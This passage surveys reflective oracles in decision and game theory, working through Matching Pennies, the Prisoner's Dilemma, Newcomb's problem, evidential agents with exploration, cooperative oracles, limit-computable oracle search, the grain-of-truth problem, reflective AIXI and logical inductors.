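Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a foundation for classical game theory, which starts from a list of players and treats them as special objects. Here the players are ordinary programs within the environment. The theorem assumes that each agent already has the others' code, or at least the correct probabilities for it. Proving that agents reach equilibrium requires a further argument if they have to learn about their opponents over many rounds, as those of Wyeth and colleagues do.

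### Matching Pennies

Let X win if the picks agree and Y win if they differ, with a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Action 1 is heads. Let x and y be the probabilities that X and Y pick heads.

X expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. By the same calculation, Y's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above one half, the oracle would have to make Y pick tails, and then X too, so x would be 0. If x were below one half, the oracle would have to make Y pick heads, and then X too, so x would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is one half. Then y is also one half, because any other value would make x either 0 or 1.

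Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with a condition that Joyce and Gibbard added to causal decision theory. An action is *self-ratifying* if it is still the best one after the agent treats having chosen it as evidence. When X plays against an accurate predictor Y, flipping a coin passes this test but choosing heads fails, because choosing heads is evidence that Y foresaw it and picked tails.

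The oracle's answers to one player can depend on the other's payoffs. Suppose X now gets only 0.5 for matching on tails. X expects y from heads and 0.5(1 − y) from tails, which are equal when y is one third. X still picks heads half the time, but Y, whose payoffs haven't changed, now picks heads only a third of the time. Y's machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle can answer 1 to Y's query a third of the time. It must use that proportion, because otherwise X's query would have a definite answer.

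### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Let the utilities be 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Action 1 is to cooperate, and q is the probability that the other agent cooperates.

Cooperating yields 0.6q on average, and defecting yields q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q. E therefore outputs 1 with probability

(0.6q − 0.2 − 0.8q + 1)/2 = 0.4 − 0.1q.

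This lies between 0.3 and 0.4 whatever q is. The oracle always answers 0, so both agents defect and get 0.2 each.

Identical agents also defect, even though each can learn from the oracle that the other will do the same thing it does. W(1) changes only one agent's action and holds the other's fixed, so they defect for the same reason as identical programs that use causal decision theory. Two FairBots cooperate in this game, but they follow a fixed rule and don't maximise anything.

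### A coordination game

Two agents each choose 1 or 0. If both choose 1, each gets 1. If both choose 0, each gets 0.5, and if they choose differently, both get 0. When the other agent chooses 1 with probability q, choosing 1 yields q and choosing 0 yields 0.5(1 − q), so E outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75q. This is above one half when q is above one third. Three outcomes are consistent:

| Each agent chooses 1 with probability | E outputs 1 with probability | The oracle must answer | Each agent's expected utility |
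|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | anything | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The oracle determines which of the three rows occurs. With some reflective oracles, both agents choose 0 forever and get half of what they could have had, even though each makes the best reply to the other. They do even worse in the middle row, because they choose differently in four matches out of nine.

### Newcomb's problem with two versions of W

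The one-call rule relies on W(a), which the oracle doesn't supply. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent already has it, and they require only that W(a) gives the real outcome when the agent takes action a. This requirement doesn't determine what W(a) returns for other actions. They follow causal decision theory, so W(a) replaces only the signal that leaves the agent's decision-making component.

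Newcomb's problem shows how much this choice matters. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between dominance (taking an action that is better in every case) and maximising expected utility. Here, each side of the conflict corresponds to a version of W. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. Action 1 is taking one box, and we divide the dollar amounts by 1,001,000 to get utilities between 0 and 1.

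| | W replaces only the agent's act | W replaces the act and the copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| **W(1), one box** | $1,000,000 if the copy takes one box, otherwise $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **W(0), both boxes** | $1,001,000 if the copy takes one box, otherwise $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **E outputs 1 with probability** | 0.4995 | 0.999 |
| **The agent takes** | both boxes | one box |
| **Payoff** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

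In the left column, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the copy does, and this small advantage puts E's probability just below one half. In the right column, the copy always does what the agent does. The oracle is the same in both columns and answers correctly in both.

The agent couldn't find out from experience which version is right either, because the two versions of W differ only in what happens if the agent takes the action it doesn't take. In the left column it takes both boxes and gets the $1,000 that W(0) forecast, and in the right column it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000 that W(1) forecast.

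The result in the right column holds even if the predictor is imperfect. If the prediction matches the agent's action with probability p, one box yields $1,000,000 × p on average and both yield $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so taking one box is better when p is above 0.5005. Replacing both outputs also makes identical agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where E's probability rises to (0.6 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.7. But with a reflective oracle, the designer again has to specify for W which programs in the environment are copies of the agent, which proof search had made unnecessary.

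### Conditioning on the action

The agent could try to get the conditional from the oracle. Because the agent is part of the world program, the oracle's answers cover the joint probability of each action and outcome. The agent can use these answers to work out what payoff to expect given that it takes action a. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the action for which this expected payoff is highest.

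To find the conditional payoff, we can write a machine that runs the whole world repeatedly until the agent takes action a, then returns the outcome of that run. This works as long as the agent sometimes takes a. If the agent never takes a, the machine runs forever, and the oracle may answer as if the machine had returned any outcome.

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor considers an agent that uses an oracle to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. With one consistent oracle, the agent always takes the $10. With another, it always takes the $5 because the oracle reports a terrible payoff for the $10. Nothing contradicts this report, since the agent never takes the $10. The report is the oracle's counterpart of a spurious proof. Taylor notes that a causal agent always has a defined payoff for each bill and takes the $10, although its forecast for the $5 then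 concerns a world in which a physical law fails.

The chicken rule doesn't carry over from proof search. The agent would have to test whether an action's probability is exactly 0, and a reflective oracle doesn't allow exact tests, as Taylor notes in the comments on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

A little exploration removes the undefined cases. Suppose the agent picks a bill at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the higher conditional payoff. Both bills now have positive probability, so the oracle must return $5 for one and $10 for the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent takes the $5 bill about once in 200 choices, for an average loss of 2.5 cents per choice.

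Exploration has to be common enough to outweigh other causes of the same action. Suppose a fault makes the agent grab the $10 bill and tear it up with probability 0.0015, and ε is 0.001. If the agent normally takes the $5, it takes the $10 by exploring with probability 0.0005 and through the fault three times as often. The expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is then $2.50, so the agent keeps taking the $5. Preventing this would require ε to be above 0.003. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* gives a similar warning about conditionals on acts that an agent almost certainly doesn't take.

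The agent must also not see in advance whether it is exploring. If it conditions on not exploring, the action it rejects again has probability 0. If its observations reveal whether it is exploring, the agent has to identify the part that reveals this and condition only on the rest.

With exploration, the agent again takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev's objection to random actions in proof-based agents applies here too, because the predictor's copy of the agent makes its own random choices and its own calls to the oracle. If the agent and the copy normally take both boxes and ε is 0.01, the copy takes one box with probability 0.005, whatever the agent does. The agent then expects $5,000 from taking one box and $6,000 from taking both. If the agent and the copy shared their random choices and the oracle's answers, the agent would expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000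 from taking both.

### Uncertainty about oneself

An agent that doesn't know its own program can learn about similar agents from its own action, even if their random choices are independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. It replaces exploration with a "grain of uncertainty", the requirement that the agent's beliefs give every possible history a positive probability. Adding one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

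For example, suppose an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma above against its twin. It assigns 45% probability to "we both always cooperate", 45% to "we both always defect" and 10% to "we both flip coins". Given that it cooperates, the agent is 90% sure that the twin always cooperates, and it expects a payoff of 0.57. Given that it defects, it expects 0.24, so it cooperates.

The same example shows how fragile these conditionals are. After one round of mutual cooperation, only the coin-flipping hypothesis still allows the agent to defect. Given that it defects, the agent therefore expects the twin to cooperate half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.6. Given that it cooperates, its expected payoff is only about 0.592. If it cares only about the current round, it defects in the second round, relying on a hypothesis it now considers about 5% likely. None of the three hypotheses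 describes what the agent actually does, which is to cooperate once and then defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this by using a class of hypotheses wide enough to include the agent's real behaviour, and proves that its agents then converge to play that is nearly optimal by their own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents have stopped taking.

### Conditional oracles

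Taylor's own solution avoids the losses caused by exploration. It uses a *conditional oracle*, which compares two conditional probabilities, such as the chances of a good outcome given action 1 and given action 0. The construction covers a finite list of machines. It draws one conditional oracle from a probability distribution, and every program uses that same oracle.

If a distribution gives every possible oracle on the list a positive probability, then both actions have positive probability, so every conditional has a definite value. For the two bills, the correct answer is then always to take the $10. Taylor counts a distribution as reflective only if it is a limit of such distributions, paired with the correct answers about them. (The full definition also allows averages of these limits.) Always taking the $5 fails this test, because if there is any chance of taking the $10, the correct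 answer is to take it. The agent therefore takes the $10 every time and never has to explore. Taylor uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists.

Because every program uses the same draw, the predictor's copy in Newcomb's problem makes the same query as the agent and gets the same answer. If the agent takes one box, the copy does too. The agent therefore takes one box, without being given its copy's location.

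The difficulties start with three actions. Taylor splits such a choice between two parts of the agent. The first part can stop, for a utility of 0, or pass control to the second part, which chooses between 0.5 and 1. The second part should choose 1, but Taylor later found a stable outcome in which it always chooses 0.5. Suppose that in a nearby distribution the combination "stop, 1" has probability 0.01, while "pass, 1" and "stop, 0.5" have probability 0.0001 each. Given that the second part chooses 1, the first part has almost always stopped, so the expected utility is only about 0.01, and the second part chooses 0.5 instead. As these small probabilities shrink towards 0, the distribution approaches one in which the first part always passes and the second always chooses 0.5. The second part still avoids 1 because of the chance that the first part stops, even though the first part never does.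 Taylor calls this a serious problem for decisions made in sequence and for games in which all players want the same thing.

An earlier attempt to bring EDT into game theory had a similar weakness. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a workshop in May 2015, defines an "evidential equilibrium" as a limit of joint distributions in which each player's action looks best given that the player takes it. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. If mutual defection has a small probability and mutual cooperation has the rest, cooperating yields 0.6 and defecting yields 0.2, and these payoffs stay the same as the small probability goes to 0.

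A commenter pointed out that the definition rules out little. A player's action passes if, for each alternative, *some* move by the other player would make that alternative no better. By this standard, the agents in the coordination game could keep choosing different actions from each other forever. If X chooses 1 and Y chooses 0, and the only other possibility is that both switch, every action yields 0, so neither agent has a better option. The report's author agreed that the definition was probably wrong, proposed another, and then withdrew that one too.

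### Choosing among the oracles

Another approach keeps the agents' conditionals unchanged and chooses a better oracle. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) presents this approach, which is joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each program has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. We then pick a reflective oracle that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some program better off without making another worse off.

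In the coordination game, a cooperative oracle selects the outcome in which both agents choose 1. It doesn't help the maximising agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is the only consistent outcome. It helps only when the programs leave several outcomes open, because its reports must still be true and the programs still follow their code.

In Garrabrant's example, two programs each cooperate with the same probability as the other, which they can do using the last section's method for imitating another program. Any probability p is consistent, and with the utilities above, each program's expected utility is 0.2 + 0.6p − 0.2p². This rises from 0.2 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 1, so a cooperative oracle selects full cooperation. An opponent can't easily exploit such a program. For example, if X is the imitating program and Y cooperates with a probability 0.1 lower than X's, or 0 if X's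 is below 0.1, the only consistent outcome is that neither ever cooperates. X still cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

Ordinary Pareto optimality can't help choose between reflective oracles, because all possible programs share the oracle. For every program with some utility function, another has the opposite one. Any change that helps the first hurts the second, so every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal. Garrabrant therefore counts only the programs involved in a computation. If a third program gets more utility when the two players defect, but neither player's code refers to it, its utility function doesn't affect the outcome of their game.

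This requires a definition of "involved". Garrabrant proposes that one program depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, directly or through a chain of such programs. He calls this definition clunky. A player that asks about the third party but ignores the answer would still count as depending on that party. He thinks a better definition is hard to find.

Garrabrant hoped to use cooperative oracles for bargaining. Each player would specify what it considers a fair outcome for itself, and the oracle would handle the rest of the bargaining. He describes the question of how a player should define fairness as "still wide open".

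The oracle can also coordinate the players by giving them correlated answers. In the coordination game, the correlated version in *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* can use a single coin flip to choose between the oracle that makes both agents choose 0 and the one that makes both choose 1. The agents then always match and get 0.75 on average. Averaging the two oracles without this correlation doesn't give a reflective oracle, because each agent would choose 1 half the time, E's probability would be 0.625, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Correlating the answers gives a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player's action is the best one given what that action reveals about the others' actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players still defect, because defecting is better whatever they learn about the other's move.

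Related proposals look for good joint outcomes without a special oracle. In *Reflective oracles and superationality*, the agents estimate each other's probabilities to within δ using about log(1/δ) queries to an ordinary reflective oracle. They aim for joint strategies within δ of Pareto-optimal ones. *Distributed Cooperation* announces a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium for any number of players and moves.

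The theory of cooperative oracles remains unfinished. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* points out that the existing results concerned the players' strategies, whereas the usual results about reflective oracles concern the oracles themselves. Its author adapted the existence proof to apply to the oracles themselves. Garrabrant stopped his series of posts because a coauthor was writing a formal paper. When a reader asked some years later whether the paper existed, he replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject.

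## Computing reflective oracles, and learning with them

The existence proof for reflective oracles relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues give a weak method for doing so. Their program guesses an oracle's answers and sometimes revises its guesses. For every query, the guesses converge to the answer of one particular reflective oracle, but the program never signals that a guess is final. Logicians call a function *limit computable* if some program can approximate it in this way.

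No program can compute a reflective oracle in the ordinary sense. Suppose a program could calculate, to any chosen precision, the probability that the oracle O answers 1 to a given query. Let T be a program that does this calculation for the query (T, 0.5), with an error below one third, and never calls O. T outputs 0 if the result is above one half, and 1 otherwise. T always halts and is deterministic, so O must answer this query with a definite 0 or 1, and T's estimate is accurate enough to tell which. T then outputs the opposite, so O's answer is wrong. Randomising keeps O consistent with the original contrary program, because that program calls O and receives a single random answer. It doesn't prevent the contradiction here, because T calculates the probability of that answer instead.

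### A search that never finishes

Leike and colleagues begin by numbering all possible queries. A *k-partial oracle* covers only the first k queries. It gives each one a probability that the answer is 1, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, so there are only finitely many k-partial oracles to try.

The test for a k-partial oracle runs the programs in the first k queries for at most k steps each. If a program calls the oracle on one of these queries, whose assigned probability is v, it receives 1 with probability v − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, where a negative value counts as 0. With the remaining probability, the run stops without an output. It also stops if the program calls the oracle on a later query. The test can therefore underestimate, but never overestimate, how often a program outputs 0 or 1. The oracle passes if it meets the two conditions for reflectivity on its k queries,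 judged by these estimates.

The search finds a k-partial oracle that passes, then refines it into a (k+1)-partial one. The refinement adds a query and can shift each earlier probability by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no refinement passes, the search goes back a level and tries another candidate.

Suppose the first query on the list is the contrary program's query about itself at threshold 0.5, and the program takes 20 steps to run. Up to level 19 the program doesn't finish, so any probability passes for this query. If the search starts with 0, it can raise this to 1/4 at level 2, 3/8 at level 3 and so on, each time covering at most half the remaining distance to 1/2. At level 20 the program finishes, and only 1/2 passes. No refinement of 0 reaches 1/2, so the search must abandon every candidate that began with 0, although nothing at level 19 had shown that they were wrong.

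The search can return to any given level only finitely often, because each level has finitely many candidates and at least one sequence of candidates passes at every level. Rounding the probabilities of a true reflective oracle gives such a sequence, since underestimating the programs' output probabilities can only make the test more lenient. The candidate at each level therefore eventually stops changing. As k grows, the underestimates rise to the true output probabilities, so the limit of the candidates satisfies both conditions on every query.

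Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive. The search is explicit, but the guarantee that it never runs out of candidates still depends on the fixed-point theorem. The search is also too slow to be practical, since level 10 alone has 1,025¹⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. Stopping early doesn't give a reflective oracle, because the guesses at any one stage form a computable oracle, and every computable oracle answers some query wrongly.

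### Why the answers don't decide halting

We can't learn whether a program halts by asking the oracle about its output, because the oracle may answer as if a program that runs forever had halted. Querying a test program that always halts doesn't solve the problem either. For any ordinary program P, we can write a program H that draws a positive whole number n with probability 1/2ⁿ and runs P for n steps. H outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. H halts with probability one, and it has a positive probability of outputting 1 if and only if P halts.

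We now ask the oracle whether H outputs 1 with probability greater than 0. If P halts, the oracle must answer 1. If P never halts, the probability is exactly 0, which equals the threshold, so the oracle may give any answer, including 1 every time. This is the same freedom that keeps the contrary program from producing a contradiction. Because of it, we can't infer from an answer of 1 whether P halts.

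Leike and colleagues prove that no program can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle. Suppose a program could do so with a limit-computable oracle O. Another program could then use O to find a stage at which a guess about O is nearly final, because whether the guess ever moves by more than some amount after a given stage is a halting question. That program could then calculate O's answer about itself to within one third and do the opposite, as T did above.

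But some reflective oracles decide halting. The conditions allow an oracle to answer 0 about H whenever P never halts. H makes no oracle calls, so we can fix these answers in advance and use the existence proof to get the rest. By the argument in the last paragraph, such an oracle isn't limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program runs forever, an oracle can complete its output in any way. Every probability distribution over sequences is therefore computable with *some* reflective oracle, even if it is far from computable without one. No single oracle covers them all, because there are only countably many programs.

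### The grain-of-truth problem

Unlike the agents of the last section, players who don't have each other's code must learn from experience. A Bayesian player starts with a class of strategies its opponents might be using and a *prior*, which gives each strategy a probability. It updates these probabilities after each round and plays a best reply to its current beliefs.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet because those strategies are themselves best replies to beliefs. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about the class.

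Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any prior over the class. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consists of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, together with the strategy that defects only after the opponent has. A patient player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, scoring 3 once instead of 2. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so defecting is the best reply. Two players who each follow their best reply end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

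Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat destroys this property. Tit for tat returns to cooperation once its opponent cooperates, so after a defection it may be worth cooperating once more to see how the opponent responds. A strategy that makes this test and gives up if it fails is in neither the original class nor the enlarged one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy may lead to an endless series of additions. Once player 2 adds player 1's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and its best reply may change too. That new reply may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it changes player 1's beliefs. The class of strategies must therefore be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

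The class of all computable strategies isn't large enough. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter, plans its actions using such an average over computable environments. No program can compute AIXI, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and each AIXI gives the other no probability.

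### Closing the loop with an oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor gave both constructions access to a reflective oracle in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). The class of hypotheses now consists of all programs that can call one fixed reflective oracle, with the oracle filling in the missing probability of those that may never halt. Leike and colleagues show that this class contains the best replies:

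1. Bisection estimates the probabilities of every program in the class.
2. A program with the oracle can therefore combine these estimates into a weighted average, so the prediction made from the prior belongs to the class.
3. Future rewards count for less and less, so the agent can estimate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead. The one-call rule then picks the better action, even if the two values are equal.
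4. The best reply is therefore a program with the oracle. So is any computable game that contains several such agents.

The third step matters because usually no program can compute a deterministic best reply, even with the oracle, although one always exists. To break a tie in a fixed way, a program would first have to detect the tie. The one-call rule lets the oracle break ties instead.

The second step is delicate because the usual weights, which halve with each extra bit of program length, sum to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. The forecast for the next symbol is the probability of the history plus that symbol, divided by the probability of the history. A lower bound on the denominator gives only an upper bound on the fraction, so the approximation fails. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that has access to its own code. Q divides by the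 probability that the oracle assigns to Q's own earlier outputs, which bisection bounds from both sides. In effect, Q's calculation assumes that Q has already been completed, and the oracle then completes it.

The resulting predictor gives every sequence at least as much probability as the weighted average does, which is enough for it to learn. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, its total prediction loss is at most the length of the shortest program for the true process. If that program is 100 bits long, the predictor loses at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

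### What the players learn to play

The convergence results depend on what the players know at the start:

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best reply | A Nash equilibrium from the first round, including in situations that never arise |
| The repeated game's rules, their own payoffs and all past moves | Bayesian best reply | After some time, play very close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
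| Neither the game nor that other players exist | Thompson sampling, explained below | The probability that each strategy is nearly a best reply tends to 1 |

Leike and colleagues proved the first and third results. They claimed that the second followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, provided that the players know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies it needs. They construct the class and prove the result without requiring players to know that the others are Bayesian. Their version also allows any finite number of moves and lets players have different sets of moves.

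In the second row, the equilibrium is for the whole repeated game. In Matching Pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, each comes to pick heads about half the time. The players are not instructed to randomise, and a Bayesian player can always find a deterministic best reply. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails look equally good.

Bayesian players who don't know the game may never get this far. In an example by Leike and colleagues, X plays heads, heads, tails over and over in Matching Pennies, while Y always plays heads. X wins two rounds in three. X could win every round by always playing heads, and Y could do so by playing the opposite of X's pattern. But each has a *dogmatic* prior, under which any departure from its present habit will almost certainly bring zero reward forever. Neither departs, so neither finds out that this is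 false, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

Thompson sampling explores more because the player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. A dogmatic player would sometimes try another pattern and discover that nothing terrible happens. This method converges in every computable game, however long and irregular, and with a limit-computable oracle the strategies are limit computable too. However, the standard simplicity weights do not sum to 1, and the prior's weights must do so or the random draw may fail.

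"Nearly a best reply" also compares the strategy only with what the player can still achieve, so a player can meet this standard and still be badly off if exploration has already caused a permanent loss. The player does not learn to predict what would happen in situations it never enters, so its threats and promises may be mistaken.

### Why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply

Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could solve the problem. Nachbar showed that, for games like Matching Pennies, a class can't have all four of these properties: players learn to predict each other, simple changes to a strategy stay within the class, every player has a nearly best reply in the class, and every randomising strategy has a deterministic stand-in. The stand-in must always choose a move that the randomising strategy plays with at least some fixed probability.

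Wyeth and colleagues show that their class lacks the last property. One strategy queries the oracle in round t about what the t-th program is likely to do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic candidate for a stand-in is the t-th program for some t, and in round t it makes a move that the strategy never makes in that round.

In their theorem, Foster and Young add a tiny random real number to each payoff, so two actions almost never have exactly equal value and rational players don't randomise. In Matching Pennies, the players must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it excludes almost all of these perturbations. They also say that the oracle can restore exact ties, because the players' priors include programs that never halt, and the oracle determines which outputs are attributed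 to those programs.

This satisfies the theorem, but it is an odd explanation of why anyone would play heads half the time. The players are indifferent because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs about programs that produce no output.

### The shared oracle

All these results require every player to use the same reflective oracle. In the coordination game of the last section, one reflective oracle makes both agents choose 1 and another makes both choose 0. If X used the first and Y used the second, they would choose differently every time, even though each oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle. Over many rounds, X could learn a pattern as simple as Y always choosing 0. In general, though, Y's strategy may not be computable with X's oracle, and then X's prior has no grain of truth.

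Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for real agents. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is most natural for one agent predicting itself, since the agent can use the same oracle for its own behaviour and for the rest of the world. The agent's predictions can converge even if the world doesn't consult an oracle, because whichever reflective oracle the agent has, the class contains every process that a program can compute to any chosen precision. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other process belongs to the class for every reflective oracle.

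Limit computability helps a little, because two designers who used the same numbered list of queries and the same search order would approach the same oracle. But they would have to agree on the list and the order in advance, and their guesses might differ at any given moment because one search had revised a guess before the other.

### An oracle for the prediction itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an oracle that answers questions about the agent's forecast directly. Given the history so far and a number p, it answers whether the probability that the next bit is 1 is greater than p. A reflective oracle instead answers questions about any program, and the agent builds its forecast from the answers. In the new proposal, the forecast is a weighted average over programs that can consult this same oracle, so the definition is again circular, but the paper proves that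 such an oracle exists.

When a program may never halt, a reflective oracle divides the probability that it doesn't halt between the outputs, whereas the new oracle leaves it out of the average, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does. But the new oracle requires all agents to share a prior as well as the oracle. Each program can also make only a limited number of oracle calls per output bit, so agents can't plan over an infinite future. In the convergence proof, they instead plan further ahead as time passes, with ever smaller errors.

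An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally. Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces long-range planning with a prediction of its own later actions, and conjectured that it would learn to act optimally under all reasonable priors. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains this agent. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a counterexample to the conjecture, a computable environment and a simplicity prior with which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the best reply to its own beliefs. As in the Matching Pennies example, the agent fails because its prior discourages it from trying something new, and a grain of truth doesn't prevent this.

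### Logical inductors

A *logical inductor* is an ordinary program that predicts other programs without an oracle, but it can be wrong for an unknown length of time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to the statements of a formal system such as PA, including unproved ones like "program P outputs 1", and revises them in each round of computation, called a day.

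The definition treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never came to reflect some simple pattern among true statements, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying the underpriced shares, so the definition rules this out.

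So the probability of every statement converges, to 1 if PA proves the statement and to 0 if PA refutes it. If a fast program lists one provable statement for each day, the probability that the inductor assigns to each day's statement on that day also tends to 1, even if the proof is far too long to find by then. If each day's statement is instead "this statement's probability today is below one half", the probabilities tend to one half, much like the probability a reflective oracle gives for the contrary program.

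These are guarantees about the limit. No program can calculate in general how long the inductor will take, because such a program could separate the statements that PA proves from those it refutes, which is impossible. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

An agent might use an inductor to answer the conditional question by dividing the probability of "I take this action and get this payoff" by the probability of "I take this action". This is unreliable for actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill always takes the $5. The inductor assigns probability 0.001 to the agent taking the $10, and 0.0009 to the agent taking the $10 and getting nothing. Both probabilities are rightly close to 0, since both statements are false. But their ratio is 0.9, so the agent expects only $1 from the $10 bill and keeps taking the $5. The ratio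 can stay the same even as both probabilities shrink towards 0. Experience doesn't correct it, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is void whenever it takes the $5.

Occasionally choosing at random would let the agent correct the ratio from experience, but it could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuse to cross in *Troll Bridge*, for the reasons given earlier.
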